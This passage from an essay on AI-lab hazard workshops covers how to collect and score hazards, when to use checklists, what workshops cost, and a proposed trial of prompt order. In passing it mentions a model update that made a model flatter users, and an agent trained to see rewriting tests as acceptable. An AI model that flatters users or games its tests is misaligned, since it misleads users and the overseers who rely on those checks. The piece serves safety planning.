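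IDEA would suit the lab once it has a list of hazards and needs to judge how likely each one is. It could also replace part of the workshop. Hereth and colleagues adapted it to collect ethical issues raised by military uses of AI to enhance human performance. Thirty-three people submitted issues, and the organisers merged duplicates, which left 62. The same people then scored these anonymously. The highest-scoring issues went to a two-day workshop with 20 of the participants. At least two "cynics" researched each issue beforehand, and no cynic was assigned an issue they had submitted.

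The cynics are worth copying because they would give a strange hazard a fair hearing before anyone dismissed it. Selecting issues by average score is more dangerous for a safety team, because it can drop a hazard that only one person rates highly. If one participant gives a hazard 950 points out of 1,000 and the other 11 give it 200 each, its average is about 263, well below an ordinary hazard that everyone gives 500. The lab could let each participant keep one hazard on the list whatever its score.

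### When to start with a checklist

Listing hazards freely first makes sense when people know enough to fill a page. Novices may not know enough. Security novices who used a threat catalogue did work of the same quality as experts who worked without one. New reviewers can therefore start with a short checklist and a worked example, provided the lab doesn't treat their lists as independent when it estimates what is missing.

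Routine releases are another exception, because a lab that changes its agent every week can't hold a half-day workshop each time. Instead, one reviewer can go through the existing list and then spend ten minutes on an open question about what has changed. The open question matters because a release can look routine and still go wrong, as happened with the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users. The lab should still hold the full workshop when the agent gets new permissions, a new reward in training or a new group of users.

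The lab also needs a checklist for known failures that nobody may skip. Before a hacking exercise, for example, someone should confirm that the test environment has no internet connection, even if nobody in a workshop thought of it. This checking doesn't require imagination, so the lab can give it to a different person on a different day to keep the checklist from narrowing the workshop's search.

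### Cost, rank and AI participants

A workshop with 14 people that lasts three hours and 40 minutes takes about 51 hours of staff time. Preparation adds 20 hours and the session on tests adds 8, for a total of roughly 80 hours, or two working weeks for one person. Anthropic's first sabotage report took about six months and, according to Bowman, required information from hundreds of people. The workshop could supply the list of pathways that such an analysis starts from, but it can't replace the analysis. Building and running the tests will cost far more than the meeting, so a lab with little money should shorten the workshop before it cuts the tests.

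Senior people can unintentionally discourage others from speaking. Private writing and unsigned notes help, and managers can join later, for the session on tests, where their authority is useful. Experience is also a poor guide to whose estimates to trust. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence from many fields that years of experience, self-ratings and colleagues' recommendations don't predict the accuracy of someone's judgments. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* adds that more confident people are no more accurate on average. These findings concern estimates, so they don't show that juniors list hazards as well as seniors do, and a person who has worked on the agent for a year knows things about it that nobody else does.

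AI models are easy to include, but people should finish their own lists first, because writers and designers who used the same model produced more similar ideas. The lab can then give several models different instructions, since a model's list depends heavily on the prompt. At least one model should come from another developer. If training has taught the agent that rewriting tests is acceptable, a closely related model may not list it as a hazard. This is an inference, but the precaution takes little effort. The facilitators should leave the models' lists out of the overlap estimate, because two runs of one model are far from independent.

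Models may be more useful for laborious work. They can merge duplicate notes, search millions of logs for an oddity a reader noticed, and work through STPA's questions for every command in a large diagram. Mylius expects systematic methods to let language models do more of the analysis, which would reduce the burden on experts.

### A trial of the order

The workshop's main rule is that people list hazards freely before they see prompts. A lab could test this rule by randomly assigning half the teams to start with free listing and half to start with the prompts. Each team would have four people and get the same briefing, the same reminder that lists are usually incomplete, the same prompts, and 30 minutes for each part. Some extra teams could list freely for the full hour, to show whether the prompts are worth using at all.

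The answer key should come from incidents and near misses that the lab has never published. Teams would review the systems as they stood before those incidents. If the lab has 20 suitable incidents, it could choose prompts that cover only 10 of them. The other 10 matter most because they test whether seeing prompts first makes people miss what the prompts leave out. At the end, participants would say which incidents they had already heard about, and the researchers would exclude those from the participants' scores.

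Before scoring, an assistant should rewrite all the hazards in one style, since phrases copied from a prompt could reveal which order a team followed. Two scorers who don't know the order would then judge the lists separately. They would measure the range of hazards using categories drawn up by someone who hasn't seen the prompts. They would count an incident as found only if someone could have known from the team's description what to check. They would also rate each hazard's plausibility.

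The number of teams depends on how large a difference matters. A common rule for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5 percent threshold, is

teams in each group = 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation between teams and *d* is the difference to detect. If teams' ranges have a standard deviation of two categories, detecting a difference of two categories takes 16 teams for each order, or 128 people in all. Detecting a difference of one category takes four times as many. The calculation counts teams instead of people because members of a team influence one another. Few labs could spare 128 reviewers, so several would probably have to run the trial together, perhaps through an outside evaluator that could keep each lab's incidents confidential.

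If teams that saw the prompts first found just as many of the omitted incidents as the other teams, with a small enough margin of error, labs could introduce the prompts whenever was most convenient. The researchers should also keep every list for at least a year and compare it with whatever goes wrong in that time. Those failures would be the only ones in the trial that nobody knew about when the teams wrote their lists.
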